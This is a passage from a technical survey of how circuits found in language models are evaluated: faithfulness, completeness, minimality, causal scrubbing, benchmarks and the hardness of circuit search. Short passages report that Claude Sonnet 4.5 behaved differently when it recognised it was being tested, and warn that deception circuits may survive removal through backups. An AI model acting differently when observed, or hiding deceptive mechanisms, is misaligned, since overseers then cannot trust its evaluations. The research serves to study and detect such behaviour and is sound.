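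The full circuit did well on the first two kinds of sample, so a researcher who had stopped there would have called it complete. The greedy search then found sets with scores as high as 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original score. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing. Whether a circuit does well on this test therefore depends on how thoroughly researchers search for sets on which it does badly.

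The criterion also can't detect the role of parts that are left in place. Wang and colleagues kept all the MLPs running in both the circuit and the model, so the MLPs' contributions were present on both sides of the comparison. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the model favor the wrong name, with an average score of −1.1. The 26-head circuit describes how attention moves the names around, and those heads depend on other parts that it doesn't describe.

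### Causal scrubbing

To test completeness, researchers remove parts of a circuit and compare averages. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a whole hypothesis at once. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers replace activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis, and check whether the behaviour persists. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its activation may come from any input.

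One hypothesis is that the original example network computes Y from A alone. The researcher may replace A only with its value on an input with the same U, which changes nothing. D may come from any input, so each run gets a randomly drawn D. In environment 1, the new D differs from the old one on half the runs, and Y changes on all of those runs. The hypothesis fails, even though it passed the invariance test and the intervention on A.

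The average of Y stays at 1.5 because the random values of D have the same distribution as the original ones, so the researcher has to compare the outputs run by run. The correlation between the original and scrubbed outputs is 0.80 in environment 1 and 0.59 in environment 2, which equals the share of variance that A accounts for in each environment.

Scrubbing also exposes the hidden role of B in the network with max(A, B). If only A and D matter, B's value can be taken from any input without changing the output. But when U = 0 and the substitute for B is 1, Y rises by 2, which happens on a quarter of the runs in environment 1. Setting B to 0 never changed the output, so the circuit {A, D} looked perfect under that test. Random substitution reveals B's effect because it can switch B on when A is off.

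Causal scrubbing can penalise an explanation for leaving something out, but not for including too much. If someone claims that A, B, D and R all matter to Y in the original network, and that each must keep the value it has on the current input, no replacement can change anything. The hypothesis then passes even though B and R do nothing.

### Looking for the worst case

Most of these scores are averages over a set of inputs, so a circuit can score well and still be badly wrong on a few of them. Suppose V is 1 on only one input in a hundred. The explanation Y = 2A is then right on 99% of inputs, and a random sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of including none where it fails.

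In worst-case evaluation, a researcher searches for the inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree most, rather than sampling typical ones. One method is to change a prompt one word at a time and keep each change that widens the gap. Trying all four inputs is enough for the example network, but nobody can try all possible prompts. The search therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst error, and failing to find a large disagreement doesn't prove that the circuit matches the model on every input.

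Even ordinary variations in the input can greatly change how faithful a circuit is. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports results for circuits found on one form of the names task and tested on others. One circuit in GPT-2 small had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on sentences with two people, the kind used to find it. The score dropped to −0.41 on sentences with added filler and to −0.62 on sentences with three people. An average over all three kinds would depend mainly on how many sentences of each the researcher included.

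Wang and colleagues used their circuit to find sentences on which the model would fail. The model identifies the wrong name by detecting that it occurs twice, so they added a sentence that repeated the right name as well. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. Adding a sentence that repeated the wrong name instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. When the right name was repeated, some heads also attended to the repeated name, which their account of the circuit doesn't cover. Their explanation predicted the failure but did not fully explain what the model did when it failed.

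### How complete published circuits are

Barez and colleagues write in their survey that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. They cite no study for the range, so it is best read as an expert estimate. Such a figure is also hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it was measured on. In the example network, the share of variance that A alone explains moves from one end of that range to the other when U becomes more common.

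Different measures of completeness can move in opposite directions. Behavioural coverage, which Barez and colleagues propose, is the share of inputs on which removing the named components has a noticeable effect. Setting A to zero changes Y whenever A was 1, so A's coverage rises from 50% in environment 1 to 90% in environment 2. But its share of the variance falls from 80% to 59%.

The most systematic comparison of search methods comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark that covers four tasks. It defines faithfulness as

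f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the difference in score between two competing answers and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing has f = 0, and one that matches the model has f = 1. The benchmark measures f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and reports the average distance from 1 over that range. Lower is better. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model tested.

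| Task | Best method | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Two-digit arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Multiple choice about an object's colour | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.18 | 0.74 |

The match is almost perfect on the two tasks researchers have studied most, but worse on more realistic ones. This may be because interpretability methods have been tuned to a few simple behaviours, though the science questions may also depend on more varied mechanisms.

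Even the perfect scores are weak evidence about small circuits, because circuits with at least half of the model's connections make up half of the range of sizes, while those with up to 1% make up only a hundredth. A method whose circuits recovered none of the model's behavior until they had 1% of the connections, and matched it perfectly from 2% upwards, would still score about 0.01. The benchmark also doesn't remove subsets of a circuit, so a circuit that leaves out backup components could get a perfect score.

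Two other results from Mueller and colleagues point to hidden causes more directly. Patching every connection separately and measuring its exact effect should in principle beat methods that only estimate the effect. It did so for the names task in GPT-2 small, where it scored 0.02, but it did worse in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where it scored 0.49 and the best estimate scored 0.01. Part of this gap may be because the exact method is slow, so the researchers had to use fewer examples for it. They also suggest that the effect of removing one connection poorly predicts the effect of removing many together. However, a method that considers many connections at once did not score best either.

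Researchers can check the connections themselves in a model trained to contain a known circuit. In one such test, the best method ranked a connection inside the circuit above one outside it 81% of the time, where chance is 50%. Exact patching did so only 28% of the time.

Explanations of very small networks can also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found gaps in both and proposed a broader explanation that included the two.

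### When a partial explanation is enough

Many researchers reply that they never needed a complete explanation. What Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability aims to do something useful with a model, and a partial account can be enough for that. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised signs of a test. Researchers identified a direction that suppressed this recognition and used it to see how the model would behave otherwise, without needing to know everything about how the model recognises tests.

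Supporters of a more ambitious approach answer that only a full account can rule out a hidden mechanism. They would judge circuits by strict tests such as causal scrubbing. Gao, who defended this position in 2025, concedes that current tools fall far short. Barez and colleagues also report the objection that waiting for complete understanding could delay useful systems, when partial understanding and good behavioural safeguards might already make them safe enough.

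A partial mechanism is good evidence that A contributes to Y, and a researcher can raise Y by raising A, but it is no evidence that nothing else contributes. If a developer removes a circuit for deceptive behaviour and announces that the behaviour is gone, the deception may still return if the model has a backup circuit. GPT-2 small, for example, went on copying names without its name movers.

Barez and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state how much of the model they examined and with what tools. They would accept the claim that no deception circuit was found among the highest-scoring 10% of components and connections, but not the claim that no such circuit exists.

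Stating the scope doesn't remove every problem. Mueller rejects, as a general rule, the argument that missing a few causes is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. If models store some kinds of information with more backups than others, the missing causes won't be random. Researchers would then keep overlooking the same kinds of mechanism, and readers couldn't identify those kinds from a statement that the researchers had examined the top 10% of components.

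## Minimality, and what to do when several explanations remain

An explanation can also include too much. Suppose someone names A, B and D as the causes of Y in the original example network, where Y = 2A + D. This explanation leaves out no cause and passes the invariance test in every environment, including those in which software overwrites internal quantities, even though B has no effect on Y.

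We can't use invariance to detect that B is redundant, because A and D still determine the output when we add B to them. An explanation should also be minimal, meaning that it contains nothing we could drop without loss.

### What counts as an idle part

The obvious test for minimality, dropping a part and checking whether the circuit still gives the right output, wrongly treats backups as unnecessary. In the modified network, Y = 2 × max(A, B) + D, dropping B from the circuit {A, B, D} doesn't change the output because A has the same effect. But B is a direct cause of Y, so a complete circuit has to include it.

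For their circuit that completes sentences with the right name, Wang and colleagues used a more lenient definition. A part v belongs in the circuit C if there is some set K of other parts of C for which

|F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))|

is large, where F is again the average performance. In other words, v has to matter in at least one damaged version of the circuit. In the modified network, taking K = {A} is enough to justify B, because removing B as well lowers the average output in environment 1 from 1.5 to 0.5. In the original network, removing B has no effect whichever other parts are missing, so B is idle.

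Which circuits are minimal in the modified network depends on the definition of minimality. If a minimal circuit can't contain anything we could drop, only {A, D} and {B, D} qualify, and neither is complete. If each part only has to matter in some context, {A, B, D} also qualifies.

The result of a minimality test also depends on the inputs. If V never varied across the prompts, the test would remove D as idle, so a narrow set of prompts can reduce a complete explanation to one that covers only part of the mechanism.

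### Four grades of minimality

A circuit from which no part can go is not necessarily the smallest possible circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate four grades of minimality with a toy network that has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six parts:

- v₁ copies x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ are both 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and 0 otherwise.
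- v₆ is always 0.

The output is 1 if an odd number of the parts in use are 1. With all six parts in use, the duplicates cancel and the output equals x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ on all four inputs. The table shows a faithful circuit of each grade.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the circuit | All six parts |
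| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

In the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}, removing only v₂ or only v₃ leaves an uncancelled copy of x₁. Removing both leaves v₁, which is enough by itself. A researcher who tested one part at a time would wrongly conclude that the circuit needs all three.

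This can happen only because adding a part sometimes breaks a faithful circuit, as adding v₂ to v₁ does. If additions never did harm, testing single removals would be sufficient. A circuit that worked without a group of parts would still work after we put all but one of them back, so we would find that one could be removed on its own. We can't assume that additions are harmless in real models. The circuit for names, for example, contains two heads that lower the model's score for the right name.

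Many search methods go through the parts of a network once and drop each one whose removal does little harm. Hadad and colleagues prove that such a pass reaches a quasi-minimal circuit. Repeating the pass until no single part can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, which may still contain a group of parts that could be removed together.

### The smallest set can be a readout

Minimality misleads badly when a researcher only observes the network. In the original example network, three of the sets that pass the invariance test in environments 1 to 3 are subset-minimal: {A, D}, {B, D} and {R}. The smallest is {R}, which contains only the readout.

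R would fail as a circuit, though, because running R alone requires ablating A and D, which makes Y and R 0 on every input.

The problem is likely to be worse in a large model, where a decision may have hundreds of direct causes but can still be read out from a single direction. A search for the shortest accurate description of recorded activations will therefore tend to find something close to the output.

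### Adding simplicity to invariance

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) bases its measure of simplicity on information instead of the number of variables. It starts with an example where invariant risk minimisation fails. The label equals a bit X₁. A second bit, X₂, agrees with X₁ more than half the time, but how often depends on the environment. A classifier computes w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ and predicts 1 if the result is more than half of w₁ + w₂.

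Every such classifier with w₁ > |w₂| makes no errors in training, so all of them are invariant, and adding more environments of this kind wouldn't rule any of them out. But most of them use X₂. For example, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. If X₂ were −1 in a new environment, an input with X₁ = 1 would score only 0.5, and the classifier would get it wrong.

Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which favours the representation with the lowest entropy, roughly the average number of bits needed to record its value. If X₁ is 1 in half of cases and X₂ agrees with it in 90% of cases, X₁ + 0.5X₂ has an entropy of about 1.47 bits. X₁ alone has an entropy of 1 bit, so the bottleneck removes X₂.

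They proved that this can repair invariant learning in linear classification, provided that the real features take only values in new environments that they also took in training. They also showed that no method can guarantee success without that condition. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) proposed something similar, and experiments in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) supported the approach.

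However, *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives a case in which the bottleneck selects the wrong feature. The misleading feature is constant within each training environment. In one environment it is always −2, while the real feature is −3 or −1. The label depends on the sign of the real feature, so the constant predicts the label equally well, and recording a constant takes no bits. The method can therefore select the misleading feature, which predicts the wrong label half the time in a new environment.

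The bottleneck doesn't help rule out readouts either. In environment 1, R takes four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits, the same as that of A and D together. An exact copy of the output can never have more entropy than a set that determines the output, because we can calculate the output from the set, and it often has less. If the network computed Y = max(A, D), R would have 0.81 bits of entropy and the real causes would have 2, so the bottleneck would select R. Ahuja and colleagues were addressing a different problem, in which the input doesn't contain the label to be predicted, whereas a network's activations do contain its decision.

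### The cost of finding small circuits

Even with a perfect test of faithfulness, finding the smallest circuit may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed this search in multi-layer perceptrons. The basic problem is to find a circuit within a given size limit that matches the network's output on one given input. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

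Finding the smallest circuit is still hard when the search is limited to shallow networks. It is also hard to find a circuit that is only close to the smallest, at least for the five kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem falls in a complexity class that is probably harder still. They leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size.

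A binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input, and the number of tests it needs grows only logarithmically with the network's size. For a graph with 32,500 connections, roughly the number in GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 tests, whereas Hadad and colleagues' procedure for finding a locally minimal circuit could take around a billion.

A quasi-minimal circuit is guaranteed to contain at least one part that matters, but any number of the others may do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why popular search methods return circuits with unnecessary parts, and why the quality of those circuits varies so much between tasks. Their proofs concern the worst case, so trained networks could be easier to search, but the researchers take past experiments as evidence against that.

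### Several minimal explanations of one network

Several explanations can remain even with unlimited computing power. The toy network of Hadad and colleagues has only 64 possible circuits, so we can check them all. Sixteen are faithful, and five of these are subset-minimal. The five are v₁ alone and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅, so no part belongs to all of them.

Choosing v₁ because it is the smallest would leave out other parts that the full network uses. Removing any one of v₁ to v₅ from the full network changes its output on some inputs. A minimal circuit shows what would be enough if the rest of the network were inactive, which can be very different from what the network does when everything is running.

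Yavuz builds on a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues enumerated the candidate explanations of small networks trained on toy tasks. Even a single circuit allowed several interpretations of what its parts compute. More than one algorithm fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and the same algorithm could fit equally well in several places in the network.

Two different algorithms can both fit the same network perfectly. Suppose a network has two input bits, a hidden quantity H that adds them, and an output that is 1 only when H = 1. Both algorithms count the ones, but one then checks whether there is exactly one, while the other checks whether the count is odd. H is 0, 1 or 2 on every input, so swapping its value between inputs can never distinguish the algorithms. They disagree at H = 3, but no input produces that value.

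### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found many different circuits in GPT-2 for completing sentences with the right name. The researchers set every connection outside a circuit to zero, so each circuit had to do the task alone. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. One pair of circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time. These two circuits shared 96 connections, while two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46.

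The circuits found in 20 searches averaged 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all of them. These 11 looked like an essential core, since on their own they produced the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of them alone, leading from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, produced it 86.7% of the time.

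But the full model can do without any one of the three connections. Removing any one left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the connections form a chain, so removing one should stop the signal as completely as removing two. In the full model, they must be doing something besides passing one signal along. When the researchers split the sentences by the order of the names and searched each half separately, they also found small, accurate circuits that used none of the three.

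It is safer to conclude that many circuits are sufficient for the task than to conclude, as Chen, Jin and colleagues do, that several mechanisms for it are active side by side in normal operation. Choosing between two names is an easy test, since guessing is right half the time. In their own theoretical account, a large network has so many possible circuits that very different ones will produce nearly the same output, and an optimised search can find such coincidences whether or not the model relies on them.

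A more demanding target made the circuits more alike. With another search method, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their combined connections when they only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

In a second experiment, Yavuz looked for alternative explanations within a single group of neurons. The questions took two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. The model has to work out that the character is Simba and then answer "Scar". Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, which asked only for the main character. The answer counted as flipped if the model scored "Simba" above "Scar". Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset.

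| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Questions with separate subsets that each flip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons, median 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons, median 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons, median 2 | 7 of 8 |

Intervening on twelve random neurons never flipped an answer, so the chosen neurons matter, but the model's answer rarely depended on all of them. In 17 of the 28 questions that flipped, either of two non-overlapping subsets of the chosen neurons could flip the answer alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 questions where the model's initial preference for the right answer was weak, and in 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs to be tested on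 new data.

Subsets that don't overlap can still be part of the same mechanism. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.5 points and each of the 12 neurons takes away 1 point. Any four neurons will flip the answer, so there are 495 minimal subsets, and we can pick three that don't overlap. But the same description covers them all, because each neuron simply takes away 1 point. The real neurons behaved somewhat like this. A scaled sum of their individual effects accounted for 84 to 90% of the variation between subsets in a typical question. Some of the apparent variety therefore comes from asking which neurons are enough to flip the answer instead of how much each one contributes.

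The subsets are minimal only within the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected, mostly for their individual effects. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the scores and didn't check what the models would write. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85 to 92% of the right answer's lead, so much of the effect may come from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

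### Holding out for one explanation

Some researchers would respond by tightening the criteria until one explanation is left. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the best reason to try. They regard the definite series of computations in a trained network as an explanation already inside the model, so researchers have something to get right. In the original example network, overwriting A and R cut the number of sets that passed the invariance test from 11 to four and left {A, D} as the smallest. The GPT-2 circuits also became more alike when they had to match more of the model's output.

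Tests can't always narrow the explanations down to one. Swaps between real inputs can't show whether the network with H detects exactly one or an odd number. In the network with max(A, B), no experiment could favour {A, D} over {B, D}, because A and B play identical roles. We can avoid that choice by naming both, but if we keep restoring detail in a large model, the explanation becomes more like a computation graph that nobody can read. Someone therefore has to decide what to leave out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves think the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and goals, including how much precision the reader needs. So a network can have several good summaries even if it has only one true computation.

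### Claiming only what the explanations share

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that can't be distinguished using the available evidence, and to treat as established only what stays the same across it. For the network with max(A, B), the established claim would be that the output depends on D and on at least one copy of U, which is true whether we start from {A, D} or {B, D}. Invariant causal prediction likewise reports only the quantities common to all the passing sets.

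This is the most honest option, and researchers can also use it to choose their next experiment if they need to know more, though often they won't. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only the group of directions that carries related concepts, while editing a piece of knowledge requires the individual directions.

However, the common part may be too small to explain anything. The 20 circuits for names shared 11 connections, and the minimal circuits in the toy network shared no parts. We also can't be sure we have found every member of the class. Adolfi and colleagues considered a weaker goal, finding a small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit, and proved that even this is NP-hard and hard to approximate.

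Explanations that name different parts may still describe the same procedure. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same procedure without having to identify that procedure. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its known circuit, which should leave the procedure unchanged. Then they check whether each model's activations are closer to its own variant's than to the other model's. The score is 1 if this happens half the time, as we would expect if the models used the same procedure, and 0 if it always happens.

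The test worked on small transformers built to follow one of six known algorithms. On the names task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, in line with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But the method relies on knowing which components lie outside the circuit. If the circuit is incomplete, a variant may no longer follow the original procedure.

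### Accepting what works

Others doubt that uniqueness matters. Joshi and colleagues discuss a proposal by Nanda and colleagues (2025) to judge interpretability by results on practical tasks that stand in for the real goal. A team that wants to steer or monitor a model can measure whether it succeeds, whereas a tidy description of the model's internals may reveal little about what the model learned. If two explanations give the same predictions in every situation the team will face, the team loses nothing by picking either.

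But the team has to know which situations those are. Suppose it accepts {A, D} as the explanation of the network with max(A, B). Whenever U = 0, it can raise Y by 2 by setting A to 1. This success doesn't show that it can always lower Y by setting A to 0. When U = 1, doing so leaves Y unchanged, because B is still 1.

Joshi and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Success on a stand-in task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would do well on the task but badly on the goal. They cite model edits that stopped working when someone paraphrased the prompt, and probes that failed on new data.

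A pragmatist can answer that these failures call for better stand-in tasks, not a unique explanation. That seems right for a system such as a spam filter, which its developers can keep testing on the messages it receives. It is much less convincing when the goal is to show that a behaviour can't occur, because an explanation the developers haven't ruled out may involve a backup mechanism that none of their tests has triggered.
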